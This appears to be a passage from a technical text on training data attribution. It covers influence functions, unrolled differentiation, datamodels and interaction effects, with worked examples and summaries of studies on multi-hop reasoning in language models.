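The sums in the previous sections add up to a model's output, but they can give zero credit to an example that the output depends on. Influence functions instead estimate, without retraining, how an output would change if the model had trained without a given example. The technique comes from robust statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

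### From a small change in weight to a predicted deletion

Deleting an example is an abrupt change, so Koh and Liang first work out what happens when the example's weight changes slightly. Write ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on example i and L(w) for the average loss over all n examples. If example i gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises

L(w) + εℓᵢ(w)

At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

∇L(w) + ε∇ℓᵢ(w) = 0

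The parameters w that solve this equation depend on ε. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H(dw/dε) + ∇ℓᵢ(w) = 0, so dw/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(w)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, an output f(x) changes at the rate ∇f(x)·(dw/dε). Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/n:

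predicted change in f(x) = (1/n) ∇f(x)·H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(w)

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how sensitive this output is to each parameter. The training gradient ∇ℓᵢ(w) measures the same for the loss on example i, and it is small if the model already fits the example well. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, this constraint is weak, so deleting an example moves the parameters further.

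Koh and Liang used a simple classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s to show why the Hessian matters. Without it, every training image of a 7 counted as helpful for recognising a new 7, because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. When they included the Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

### A regression with three points

Suppose a model predicts wx for an input x, and we fit its single parameter w to the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2) by minimising half the mean squared error. The best w is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². Here that is 14/14 = 1. The Hessian is the mean of x², which is 14/3.

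For the point (3, 2), the model predicts 3 instead of 2, so the training gradient is (3 − 2) × 3 = 3. At x = 1, the output equals w, so its gradient is 1. The formula predicts that deleting the point changes the output by (1/3) × (3/14) × 3 = 0.21. Refitting w to the other two points gives 8/5, so the actual change is 0.60.

| Training point | Term in a sum that rebuilds the output | Estimated change if deleted | True change |
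|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.14 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| (2, 3) | 0.43 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| (3, 2) | 0.43 | +0.21 | +0.60 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but they are too small because the formula uses the curvature with the deleted point still included. The point (3, 2) supplies 9/14 of that curvature. In a large dataset, a single point usually supplies very little of it, so the error is nearly zero.

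The second column lists the terms of an ordinary kernel sum, with weight y/14 and similarity xᵢx. They add up to the output, 1. The estimates in the third column add up to zero, as they always do when training reaches a minimum without a penalty, because the training gradients cancel there. They cannot reconstruct the output and are not meant to. The two columns can differ greatly for the same point. The point (3, 2) contributes 0.43 to the kernel sum, but it lowers the output because it lies below the line through the other points.

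The prediction is still a weight times a similarity between gradients, because the training gradient equals L′ᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the loss derivative from the earlier sections. Without H⁻¹, that similarity is the tangent kernel at the end of training. The Hessian changes how much each direction contributes to the similarity. The weight L′ᵢ is, up to a constant, the one that representer points use.

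### What the estimate means for a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached the only minimum of the loss. Neural networks have many minima, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse. A common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

Koh and Liang tested a damped version on a small image network that had not converged. For the 100 training images with the most influence on one test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, after each deletion they continued training from the trained network instead of restarting from random parameters.

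That choice matters a great deal, as Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of these arise because the formula answers a different question:

- It describes a change near the trained parameters, while retraining from scratch may end at another minimum.
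- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Further training also improves the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with the deletion.

The other two are true errors, which come from treating a curved response as a straight line and from approximating H⁻¹. These errors were much smaller in almost all the networks tested.

The influence formula estimates what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. To compute this response, one starts from the trained network and raises the loss on one example, while penalising any change in the network's parameters or in its outputs on the training data. On five networks trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with this response, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. *Steering by Influence* (2026) repeats the point that the usual damped formula is the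 exact influence for this response, not a poor approximation of the original one.

For the fact "Bob lives in Paris", the proximal response describes a finished model that is adjusted to give the fact a slightly lower probability and otherwise stays the same. The removal standard describes a model trained without the fact. These two models can differ considerably if the fact helped shape the features that represent other people.

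Chance also explains part of the mismatch with retraining. Two training runs on identical data produce different networks, and deleting one example from a large dataset usually changes the network less than a new random start does. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore define influence in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* as a change in the distribution of outputs over random runs. In their view, a low correlation with individual retraining runs may reflect noise in the runs rather than a fault in the estimate. Bae and colleagues used only 20 deletions per network, so their negative correlations deserve some caution.

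An average over runs can hide an important effect. In one regression task that Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied, deleting a certain training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions do not require a unique minimum. Under certain conditions, including a shrinking step size and convergence to a local minimum, the exact sensitivity of a training run approaches the influence formula plus a part in flat directions of the loss. On a small regression task, the two correlated at about 0.9 late in training, and the flat part hardly affected the predictions.

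### Making the calculation affordable

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and columns. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) handled models with up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, and EK-FAC treats these as independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each. A final step corrects the curvature in each resulting direction.

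EK-FAC matched the accuracy of an older iterative method and was orders of magnitude faster. But Grosse and colleagues measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response and left open how well that response captures the training effects people care about. They also used only some of each model's layers and searched only a fraction of its pretraining text.

TRAK, which Tong and colleagues analysed, reduces computation by projecting each gradient onto a small number of random directions. It can store these compressed gradients and reuse them for many queries. TrackStar, a related method for searching pretraining data, also scales all gradients to the same length so that examples with unusually large gradients do not dominate the results of every query.

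### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach, called unrolling, differentiates the training procedure itself. If the weight of an example changes at step k, the parameters shift slightly at that step, and the shift carries through every later step. In a direction with curvature σ, a step of size η multiplies the shift by 1 − ησ, so later training erases the shift quickly where the loss curves sharply and preserves it where the loss is flat. Unrolling doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it accounts for when the example appeared in training, whereas the ordinary influence formula uses only the final parameters.

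That difference matters for facts that a model combines, because the order of the training data affected the inferences in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

Exact unrolling used to require storing every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. Over K steps, the factor 1/σ from the inverse Hessian becomes

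(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

This is close to 1/σ where the curvature is high and close to ηK where it is low, because a limited number of steps can move the parameters only a limited distance. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) has a similar effect, so it can be interpreted as accounting for the limited number of steps. With a single segment, SOURCE approximately reduces to an influence function.

SOURCE needed only six saved versions of each model, and it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods did on models with up to 120 million parameters. The main measure was the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and add up the scores of the examples in each subset, which assumes that the scores are additive. They then check how closely the ranking of the subsets by these totals matches their ranking by the retrained models'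 outputs.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the exact derivative of an output with respect to the weight of every training example. Their method stores some checkpoints and reruns the steps between them when it needs an intermediate model (*GUILD*, 2026). One derivative calculation for an output then gives predictions for every possible deletion. They also fix the random initialization and the order of the data, so that they predict how one particular model would have turned out.

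MAGIC was tested by deleting random sets of 1 percent of the training data and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.96, against about 0.25 for the best of the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

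Much of the error in influence estimates therefore comes from approximating the derivative rather than from relying on one. But a random 1 percent of the data seldom contains the few examples behind a particular answer, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of deleting exactly those examples. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom have to adjust them first.

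### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that they mostly do not. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters and tried to trace outputs back to the right kind of training example. In one test, about 8 percent of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. When a model produced a harmful output, the example that the influence methods ranked highest was harmful in at most 21 percent of cases. Ranking examples by simply comparing the model's internal features put a harmful example first in at least 96 percent of cases.

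These tests count an example as influential if it belongs to the same category as the output, which favours methods based on resemblance. The tests would mark a method wrong for selecting a sentence like "Alice lives in Paris" when the output is about languages. Li and colleagues also trained models only on the examples that each method selected. On two of three tasks, the examples selected by feature similarity produced better models. This supports using feature similarity to choose data, but it does not measure the effect of deleting an example.

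Of the three reasons Li and colleagues suggest for the failures, the most convincing is that damping can overwhelm a Hessian whose curvature lies in only a few directions. The Hessian correction then has almost no effect, and the score reduces to a plain comparison of gradients. In their experiments, which did not include EK-FAC, methods with and without a Hessian often gave similar results. They also argue that changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour. This argument is weaker, because the formula multiplies the change in parameters by the gradient of the output in question.

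In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention and selected the top and bottom 2.5 percent. They then retrained the models with these examples deleted or given double weight, and repeated both changes with random examples. The effects were weak and inconsistent, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and did not reliably exceed those of random examples. Varying the weight did not produce the expected pattern either.

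Luo and colleagues got a different result when they kept the selected prompts but rewrote the responses. Teaching the model to abstain on those prompts made it abstain more on new questions, and teaching it to answer them made it abstain less. Both effects were generally larger than with random prompts. They also tested refusals of unsafe requests. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores mean safer, and the unmodified training data gave 0.841. "Supportive" and "opposing" are the two ends of the influence ranking.

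| Change to the training data | Supportive examples | Opposing examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of supportive examples lowered the model's safety score, although it should have made the model safer. Rewriting the same examples to comply halved the score. On one of the other safety tests, rewriting random examples lowered the score nearly as much, so the advantage of selecting examples varied across tests.

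The derivation suggests a reason for the contrast. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient, so deleting it has little effect. A new response that contradicts what the model has learned has a large gradient. Koh and Liang's formula for replacing an example subtracts the old gradient from the new one. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with responses rewritten to abstain, the scores shifted strongly towards abstention. Influence functions can therefore find prompts that are relevant to a behaviour even when they fail the removal standard.

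It is unclear from Luo and colleagues' results whether the failure comes from EK-FAC or from extrapolating from a derivative to the effect of deleting 2.5 percent of the data. MAGIC's results on Gemma-2B make EK-FAC a plausible cause. Computing exact derivatives for the abstention task would help distinguish between these explanations.

### When the exact derivative misleads

Even an exact derivative can give a poor estimate of how removing an example changes a composed answer. A calculation with the table for Bob and Alice shows this. The model trains on the same three facts, with half the squared error as the loss for each. The training objective also includes a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of each feature vector, so the model fits the facts closely but not perfectly. It gives Alice's language a score of 0.84.

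| Deleted fact | Change predicted by the exact derivative | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Bob lives in Paris | +0.01 | about −0.84 |
| Bob speaks French | −0.07 | −0.84 |
| Alice lives in Paris | −0.07 | −0.84 |

All three estimates are far too small, but this has little to do with composition. If the model had memorised a single unrelated fact under the same penalty, the derivative would predict a fall of 0.1, while the true fall would be 0.9. Without the penalty, the model would fit every fact exactly, so all the training gradients would be zero, and therefore every estimate would be zero too.

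The wrong sign for "Bob lives in Paris" does come from composition. Giving the fact slightly less weight lowers Bob's score for Paris, which raises Alice's score for French, as in the earlier calculation. The single pattern behind the table forms as long as the fact has a reasonable weight, but not when the fact is removed.

If the training data contains many people like Bob, the derivative might accurately predict the effect of deleting one of them, but it would not show the effect of deleting the whole group. Koh and Liang noted that their method depends on the model not changing too much, and left the effect of removing a whole subpopulation as an open question.

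Grosse and colleagues expect a similar limitation in large language models. They expect the formula to miss the formation of complex circuits (groups of units that carry out a computation together) and large reorganisations of a model's features, because it describes changes close to the trained parameters. Unrolling follows the whole training run and can account for the order of the data, but it also takes its derivative with the example at full weight, so it would give the same wrong sign for "Bob lives in Paris".

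## When training examples matter only together

Influence functions score training examples individually, and a group's score is usually the sum of its members' scores. When an answer requires two facts, no set of individual scores can give the correct sum for every group.

Let A be "Alice lives in Paris" and B be "people in Paris speak French". Write z_A = 1 if the training data contain A and 0 if they don't, and define z_B in the same way. If a model answers "French" exactly when it has trained on both facts, its score for that answer is the product z_A z_B. An additive predictor instead has the form

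b + a_A z_A + a_B z_B

where b is a baseline and a_A and a_B are the scores of the two facts. The table compares the true score with three additive predictors:

| Training data | True score | Removal effects | Shapley values | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The two removal effects add up to 2, so a predictor that uses them needs a baseline of −1 to get single deletions right. It therefore predicts −1 for a model trained on neither fact.

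An example's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the output when that example is added to the training set, taken over every possible order of adding the examples to an empty set. In half the orders A comes first and changes nothing, and in the other half it comes second and raises the score by 1, so its Shapley value is one half. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with all the data and the output with none, so they meet the reconstruction standard apart from a baseline. But here they predict that deleting one fact halves the score, when the deletion actually reduces it to zero.

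Changing the scores can't fix this, because any additive predictor's predictions for "A and B" and "neither" add up to the same total as its predictions for "A only" and "B only", whereas the true totals are 1 and 0.

Redundant examples cause the opposite error. Suppose two documents state that Alice lives in Paris, and either one is enough for the model to learn it. Deleting one document changes nothing, so both removal effects are zero, but deleting both removes the answer. The Shapley values are again one half each, because the document added first gets all the credit and each document comes first in half of the orderings. The values are therefore the same whether the model needs both examples or either one is enough.

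*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) describes a curve that distinguishes facts the model needs together from redundant documents. The curve plots the average effect of adding an example when every other example is present with probability t. It is t for two facts that the model needs together and 1 − t for two redundant documents. The removal effect is the height of the curve at t = 1, which is 1 for the facts and 0 for the documents. The Shapley value is the area under the curve, which is 1/2 in both cases.

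Real training data would usually combine both patterns. Suppose two documents state A, two others state B, and the model needs one of each to answer correctly. Deleting any one document has no effect. Deleting both documents for A makes the model fail, while deleting one for A and one for B changes nothing. Each document has a Shapley value of one quarter of the full score, so adding the values predicts that deleting any two documents halves the score, which is wrong for every pair.

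### Learning from many retrained models

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. To build one, researchers train many models on different subsets of the data, record an output of each, and fit a function that predicts the output from the list of included examples. Because a datamodel is fitted directly to the results of retraining, it doesn't need the gradients and Hessians used in influence functions. A linear datamodel gives each example a fixed score, like those in the last column of the table above. Ilyas and colleagues fitted theirs using the LASSO, a form of regression that sets many of the scores to zero, for image networks trained on CIFAR-10 (described in *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

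Linear datamodels can predict well even when examples interact. One likely reason is that a linear fit captures part of an interaction. In the table, all four of the linear fit's predictions are wrong, but they explain two thirds of the variation in the true score. When an answer needs k facts and every subset of those facts is equally likely, a linear fit explains k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variation. This fraction falls to 3/7 for three facts and 4/15 for four.

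The other reason is that large random subsets resemble one another. Suppose 100 documents support an answer, and a model trained on m of them gets it right with probability 1 − 0.97ᵐ. A random half of the data nearly always contains between 40 and 60 of these documents. Over that range the probability rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and a straight line between the two ends stays within about 0.01 of the true value. But if we extend the line to m = 0, it gives 0.43, when the true probability is 0. Accuracy on random subsets is therefore weak evidence that a weighted sum would be accurate for the deletions that would test an explanation, such as removing everything that states a particular fact.

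### Products instead of sums

Heidari and colleagues prove how complicated the interactions become when questions require several facts. They divide the training data into groups and assume that a model answers a question correctly exactly when its training data include every group the question needs. A model's accuracy is then a weighted sum of products, with one product per question. If one question needs groups 1, 2 and 3 and another needs groups 3 and 4, for example, the accuracy is

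½ z₁z₂z₃ + ½ z₃z₄

All the weights are positive, so the products cannot cancel each other. A question that combines k facts from k different groups therefore produces a k-way interaction, which a formula with only smaller interactions cannot reproduce.

A general formula with every possible interaction among d groups has 2ᵈ terms, or about 17 million for 24 groups. But a long product isn't complicated in itself. Heidari and colleagues therefore limit the number of products instead of their length, and write the prediction as a sum of R products, each with one factor for every group:

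(α₁ + β₁z₁)(α₂ + β₂z₂)…(α_d + β_d z_d) + …

If a group's β is zero, the group has no effect on that product. With 24 groups and R = 4, the formula has 192 parameters. A variant called a tensor train replaces the numbers with small matrices and multiplies them in a chain. The formula and the tensor train are both tensor network datamodels.

The main experiment used arithmetic as a stand-in for facts. The entities were the numbers from 0 to 30, and each relation added a fixed amount, wrapping around at 31. A question gave a starting number and three relations to apply in turn, as in 2 → 6 → 13 → 16. In each of ten sequences of relations, the model could learn two of the relations only from removable groups of training examples. Three interchangeable groups covered each of these relations, for 24 groups in all. During training, the model saw each of these relations only alongside generic ones,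 so the test questions combined relations it had learned separately.

Heidari and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on each sampled subset of the groups and measured the log probability of the correct final number. They then fitted several datamodels to 1,024 of these results, which cover about 0.006 percent of the possible subsets. The table shows the datamodels' errors, where lower is better. The last column shows errors on a harder test, predicting the effect of removing all the groups that teach one relation.

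| Datamodel | Error on new subsets | Error on removing a whole relation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairs | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Up to three-way interactions | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Selected interactions, up to three-way | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel regression | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The tensor train's error on new subsets was 89 percent lower than the linear datamodel's. More training subsets would probably not have closed the gap, because doubling them from 512 to 1,024 lowered the linear model's error only from 0.687 to 0.669.

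The two models with three-way interactions beat the linear model on new subsets but were worse at predicting the effect of removing a whole relation. So a datamodel can fit typical subsets well and still be wrong about the one deletion that would show what an answer depends on.

This task was designed to suit the new method. In theory, each outcome should follow a rule with a compact product form, and the interchangeable groups contained identical examples. When a subset had no source for a relation, the researchers also tied that relation to "add nothing", which probably made the effect of a missing fact sharper than it would be in ordinary text. The experiment shows how an answer depends on separately learned relations, but it doesn't show that a network can join them internally, because the model wrote out the intermediate numbers before answering.

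The gain was smaller on a language model. Heidari and colleagues adapted Huang and colleagues' task about sport and music, and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on different subsets of the examples. They measured R², the share of variation that a datamodel explains on subsets not used to fit it. R² rose from 0.579 for the linear datamodel to 0.668 for a sum of five products, and to 0.734 when they combined several such fits. Across 15 ways of splitting the data, the standard deviation was 0.048 for the linear datamodel and 0.084 for the single sum of products, so the improvement from a single fit is modest.

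Datamodels with pairwise terms scored 0.556 and 0.565 on this task, no better than the linear one. If the outcome depended on pairs of one sport example and one music example, these models should have gained the most. Either the real interactions involve more examples or there was too little data to estimate the pairs. On a standard news classification task, which doesn't require combining facts, kernel regression and models with only small interactions did better overall than tensor networks.

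### Correcting the scores instead

Retraining a large model a thousand times is seldom feasible, so other researchers have tried to build interactions into methods that need less computation. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found in 2019 that influence estimates systematically understated the effect of removing a whole group of examples, according to *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023). Redundancy would produce this error, because each example looks dispensable while the others remain. If the model needs several facts together, the estimates would instead overstate the effect, since each fact would get credit for the whole answer.

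Guu and colleagues point out that redundancy also distorts rankings. Influence functions split credit among equivalent examples, so 100 examples that all teach an essential fact can each rank below a single example that teaches something minor. Methods that track the loss during training tend to credit whichever example came first.

Simfluence replaces the score with a simulated training run. The simulator predicts the loss on a test example after each step from the loss before it:

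new loss = α × old loss + β

where α and β depend on the training examples in that step. If two examples each have α = 0.5 and β = 0, and the loss starts at 100, the first example lowers it to 50 and the second to 25. The same example therefore has a larger effect when it comes earlier. Guu and colleagues fitted the simulator to the recorded losses of earlier runs. In tests on fine-tuned language models, it doubled the rank correlation with the true final losses compared with existing methods and reduced the squared error by 75 percent.

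But this simulator can't represent the combined effect of the facts about Alice if the network trains on them in separate steps. Training on A or B alone leaves the loss for "French" unchanged, so the simulated loss is still at its starting value after a step on A followed by a step on B. Learning A changes the real network in a way that this loss doesn't show, and the simulator tracks only that loss.

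*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples to the usual influence formula. The usual formula assumes the output changes linearly with the parameters, whereas the new term includes the output's curvature. Two examples interact if deleting each one would push the parameters in related directions, as measured by that curvature. For a simple classifier, the paper shows that similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with different labels are complementary because together they determine the boundary between classes.

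On six dataset-model combinations, the new scores predicted the effects of deleting groups of training examples substantially better than the ordinary scores did. Heo and colleagues also used the new scores to choose instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, and the resulting models did best on five of seven tasks. The improvement came from avoiding examples that repeat one another.

A chain of facts is harder, for two reasons. The method still adds up separate estimates of how each example moves the parameters. If the model already fits every fact exactly, those estimates are all zero, and so is the interaction term. Pairs are also too few for longer chains. Suppose an answer needs three facts and we know every single and pairwise effect exactly. Starting from a score of 1, deleting all three facts subtracts 1 for each fact and adds 1 back for each pair:

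1 − 3 + 3 = 1

The pairwise formula predicts that the answer survives without any of the facts behind it. Only the three-way term brings the total to 0.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores whole subsets of training examples instead of summing over individual examples. A subset's score is how much uncertainty about an output increases when the subset is removed, estimated with a kernel model based on the network's gradients. Two copies of a document therefore count for little more than one. However, the kernel model's uncertainty depends on the training inputs, not their labels. If the input is "Alice lives in" and the label is "Paris", the city is needed to infer what language Alice speaks, but it affects the score only through changes that training has already made to the kernel.

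### When transformers join stored facts

The analysis above assumes that a model with both facts will combine them. Models often don't, and in those cases the product z_A z_B is the wrong description.

In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on individual facts and some of the two-hop questions that follow from them. The models learned to answer other two-hop questions only when training continued long after they had fitted the training data, a pattern called grokking. Even then, they failed on two-hop questions about facts that had never appeared in any two-hop question during training. Because the models learn to combine facts so late, the effect of removing a fact can depend on when training stops. A model that has memorised facts A and B but not yet learned to combine them gives the same wrong answer with or without A, so the effect of removing A is zero.

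Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran a stricter test on larger models. They invented 693 chains of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, then had to answer the two-hop questions for those 243 chains.

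The models recalled the individual facts perfectly, and they usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose losses the researchers could measure, the loss on the correct city was about the same as on a random city from the other answers.

Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies. They stored the first fact of each chain in the lower layers and the second in the layers above, so that the model could look them up in order. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally. Neither remedy worked, so although storing a fact in the right layers mattered in Feng and colleagues' experiments, it is not always enough.

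The models did succeed when both new facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They also succeeded when one fact came from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The question about Alice is the same kind of case if the model already knows what language people in Paris speak.

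The interaction between A and B depends on how we divide the training data into units, as well as on the logic of the question. If A and B are in the same document, deleting that document removes both, and a single score describes the effect correctly. If they are in separate documents and the model never combines them, neither has any effect on the answer.

Questions about the real world add another complication, because a model may be able to answer them without combining the facts involved. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" together many times, so it could answer without using her birth year or the host of that year's Games. They therefore exclude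 questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training.

Newer models are much better at this than the ones Balesni and colleagues tested. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately. The questions were designed so that guessing or recalling a memorised answer would not help.

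| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance with four. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the models more room to compute. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 and 18 percent. Greenblatt could not directly switch off Gemini's written reasoning and counted any response containing it as wrong, which leaves a small chance that some hidden reasoning raised the scores. Gemini 3 Pro is about a year old, and the steep rise since GPT-4 suggests that later models do better.

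In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of two to four steps. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* finds evidence that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it can write out the intermediate step. A single score for "Alice lives in Paris" then mixes its effect on answering where Alice lives with its effect on using that answer in a further step.

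### What credit a bridge deserves

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a simple way to make small transformers combine separate facts. In their synthetic data, "Paris" appears as an answer in one fact ("Alice lives in Paris") and as part of the question in another ("Paris speaks French"). Nothing in the training data requires the model to treat the two uses of "Paris" as the same thing. Lin and colleagues therefore added what they call identity bridges, examples in which the model receives an entity and has to return it, such as Paris → Paris.

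With these examples, models answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly in the simplest setting, even though they had never trained on one. Lin and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, the correct answer scores above every alternative if the training data include the bridges, and below at least one alternative if they don't. The proof assumes that there are many entities, that each step has a single relation, and that the parameters have reached the optimum gradient descent tends towards.

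The reason is the same as in the two-by-two table for Bob and Alice, with the input "Paris" in Bob's place. Because "Paris → Paris" and "Alice → Paris" share an output, Alice and the input "Paris" end up with similar features. In that simplified calculation, the bridge's term in the path-kernel sum is zero, as was the term for "Bob lives in Paris".

Removing a bridge has as much effect as removing either fact. Lin and colleagues hid or mislabeled some of the bridges, and the share of two-hop questions that the model answered correctly closely followed the share of bridges left intact. We would expect this if each bridge is necessary for the questions that pass through its entity. In that case, the outcome is a product of three variables, one for each fact and one for the bridge, and each has a removal effect of 1 and a Shapley value of one third.

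The bridge "Paris is Paris" affects which answer the model gives, not just whether it can learn. It is therefore reasonable to give it as much credit as the premise "Alice lives in Paris", even though it contains no information about Alice or French. Suppose someone swapped two of the bridges, so that the model learned Paris → Berlin and Berlin → Paris. By the same argument, the one-layer model would infer that people who live in Berlin speak French. People don't need the bridge as a premise because they already know that both uses of "Paris" refer to the same city. An explanation that left it out would be more plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but less faithful.

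A pretrained language model is different because it can learn to copy a word from nearly any text. Lin and colleagues asked saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in pretraining to repeat a given word, and concluded that language models acquire an ability like the identity bridge during pretraining. That ability may be essential to a two-hop answer, but so many texts support it that deleting any one of them would change nothing. A ranking of individual documents would therefore miss it, and Shapley values would divide the credit among so many texts that each share would be too small to notice.

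This may also help explain why the models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment succeeded when one fact was familiar but failed when both were invented. A pretrained model has had a lot of practice both producing and reading the word "Python", but none with Hay as a person. The experiment did not test this explanation. Hay's name was also an ordinary word that the models could already copy, so an inability to repeat words cannot fully explain the failure.

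Accuracy fell as the number of relations per person rose from one to nine, both in the one-layer model and in several kinds of full transformer. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models tend to link the person directly to the answer instead of going through the intermediate entity. A direct link is enough if Alice has only one possible answer. If she has one answer for the city where she lives and another for the city where she was born, the link makes both likely, and the model also has to identify which one the question is about. Starting from smaller parameters, or penalising large ones more strongly, recovered much of the accuracy and made the model's internal state after "Alice lives in" more similar to its state after "Paris".

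### Reading an interaction

Interactions make a datamodel more accurate, but they also make it harder to use as an explanation. A set of 50,000 training images has 50,000 individual scores and about 1.25 billion pairs. Even a short formula can be hard to read in the wrong form. For the example with two documents for each of two facts, the outcome is

(z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄)

Suppose a model needs document 1 or 2, and also document 3 or 4, to produce an answer. Multiplying out this simple rule gives nine terms, including a four-way interaction and several negative terms. A person who saw that list would have trouble recovering the rule, and would probably misread the negative terms as evidence against the answer.

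Tensor networks keep the products together, but their fitted factors are hard to interpret directly because every group has its own pair of numbers in every product. The fitted model can still help find groups that matter together. In a version of the arithmetic task with 12 groups, Heidari and colleagues ranked all sets of three groups by their predicted interaction. With enough observed subsets, the tensor train was much better than the other datamodels at finding sets that covered all three required relations. This method only works if the data has already been divided into a manageable number of groups, and the choice of groups determines which interactions can appear.

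In ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues instead fit many small decision trees to the results and keep only the strongest interactions. On CIFAR-10, the redundant sets were training images that looked very much alike. Complementary sets mixed images from different classes, which together helped place the boundary between those classes. People can check such findings by looking at the images. But Butler and colleagues caution that interactions are harder to understand than individual scores, and their method works less well when a large interaction does not come with smaller ones among the same examples.

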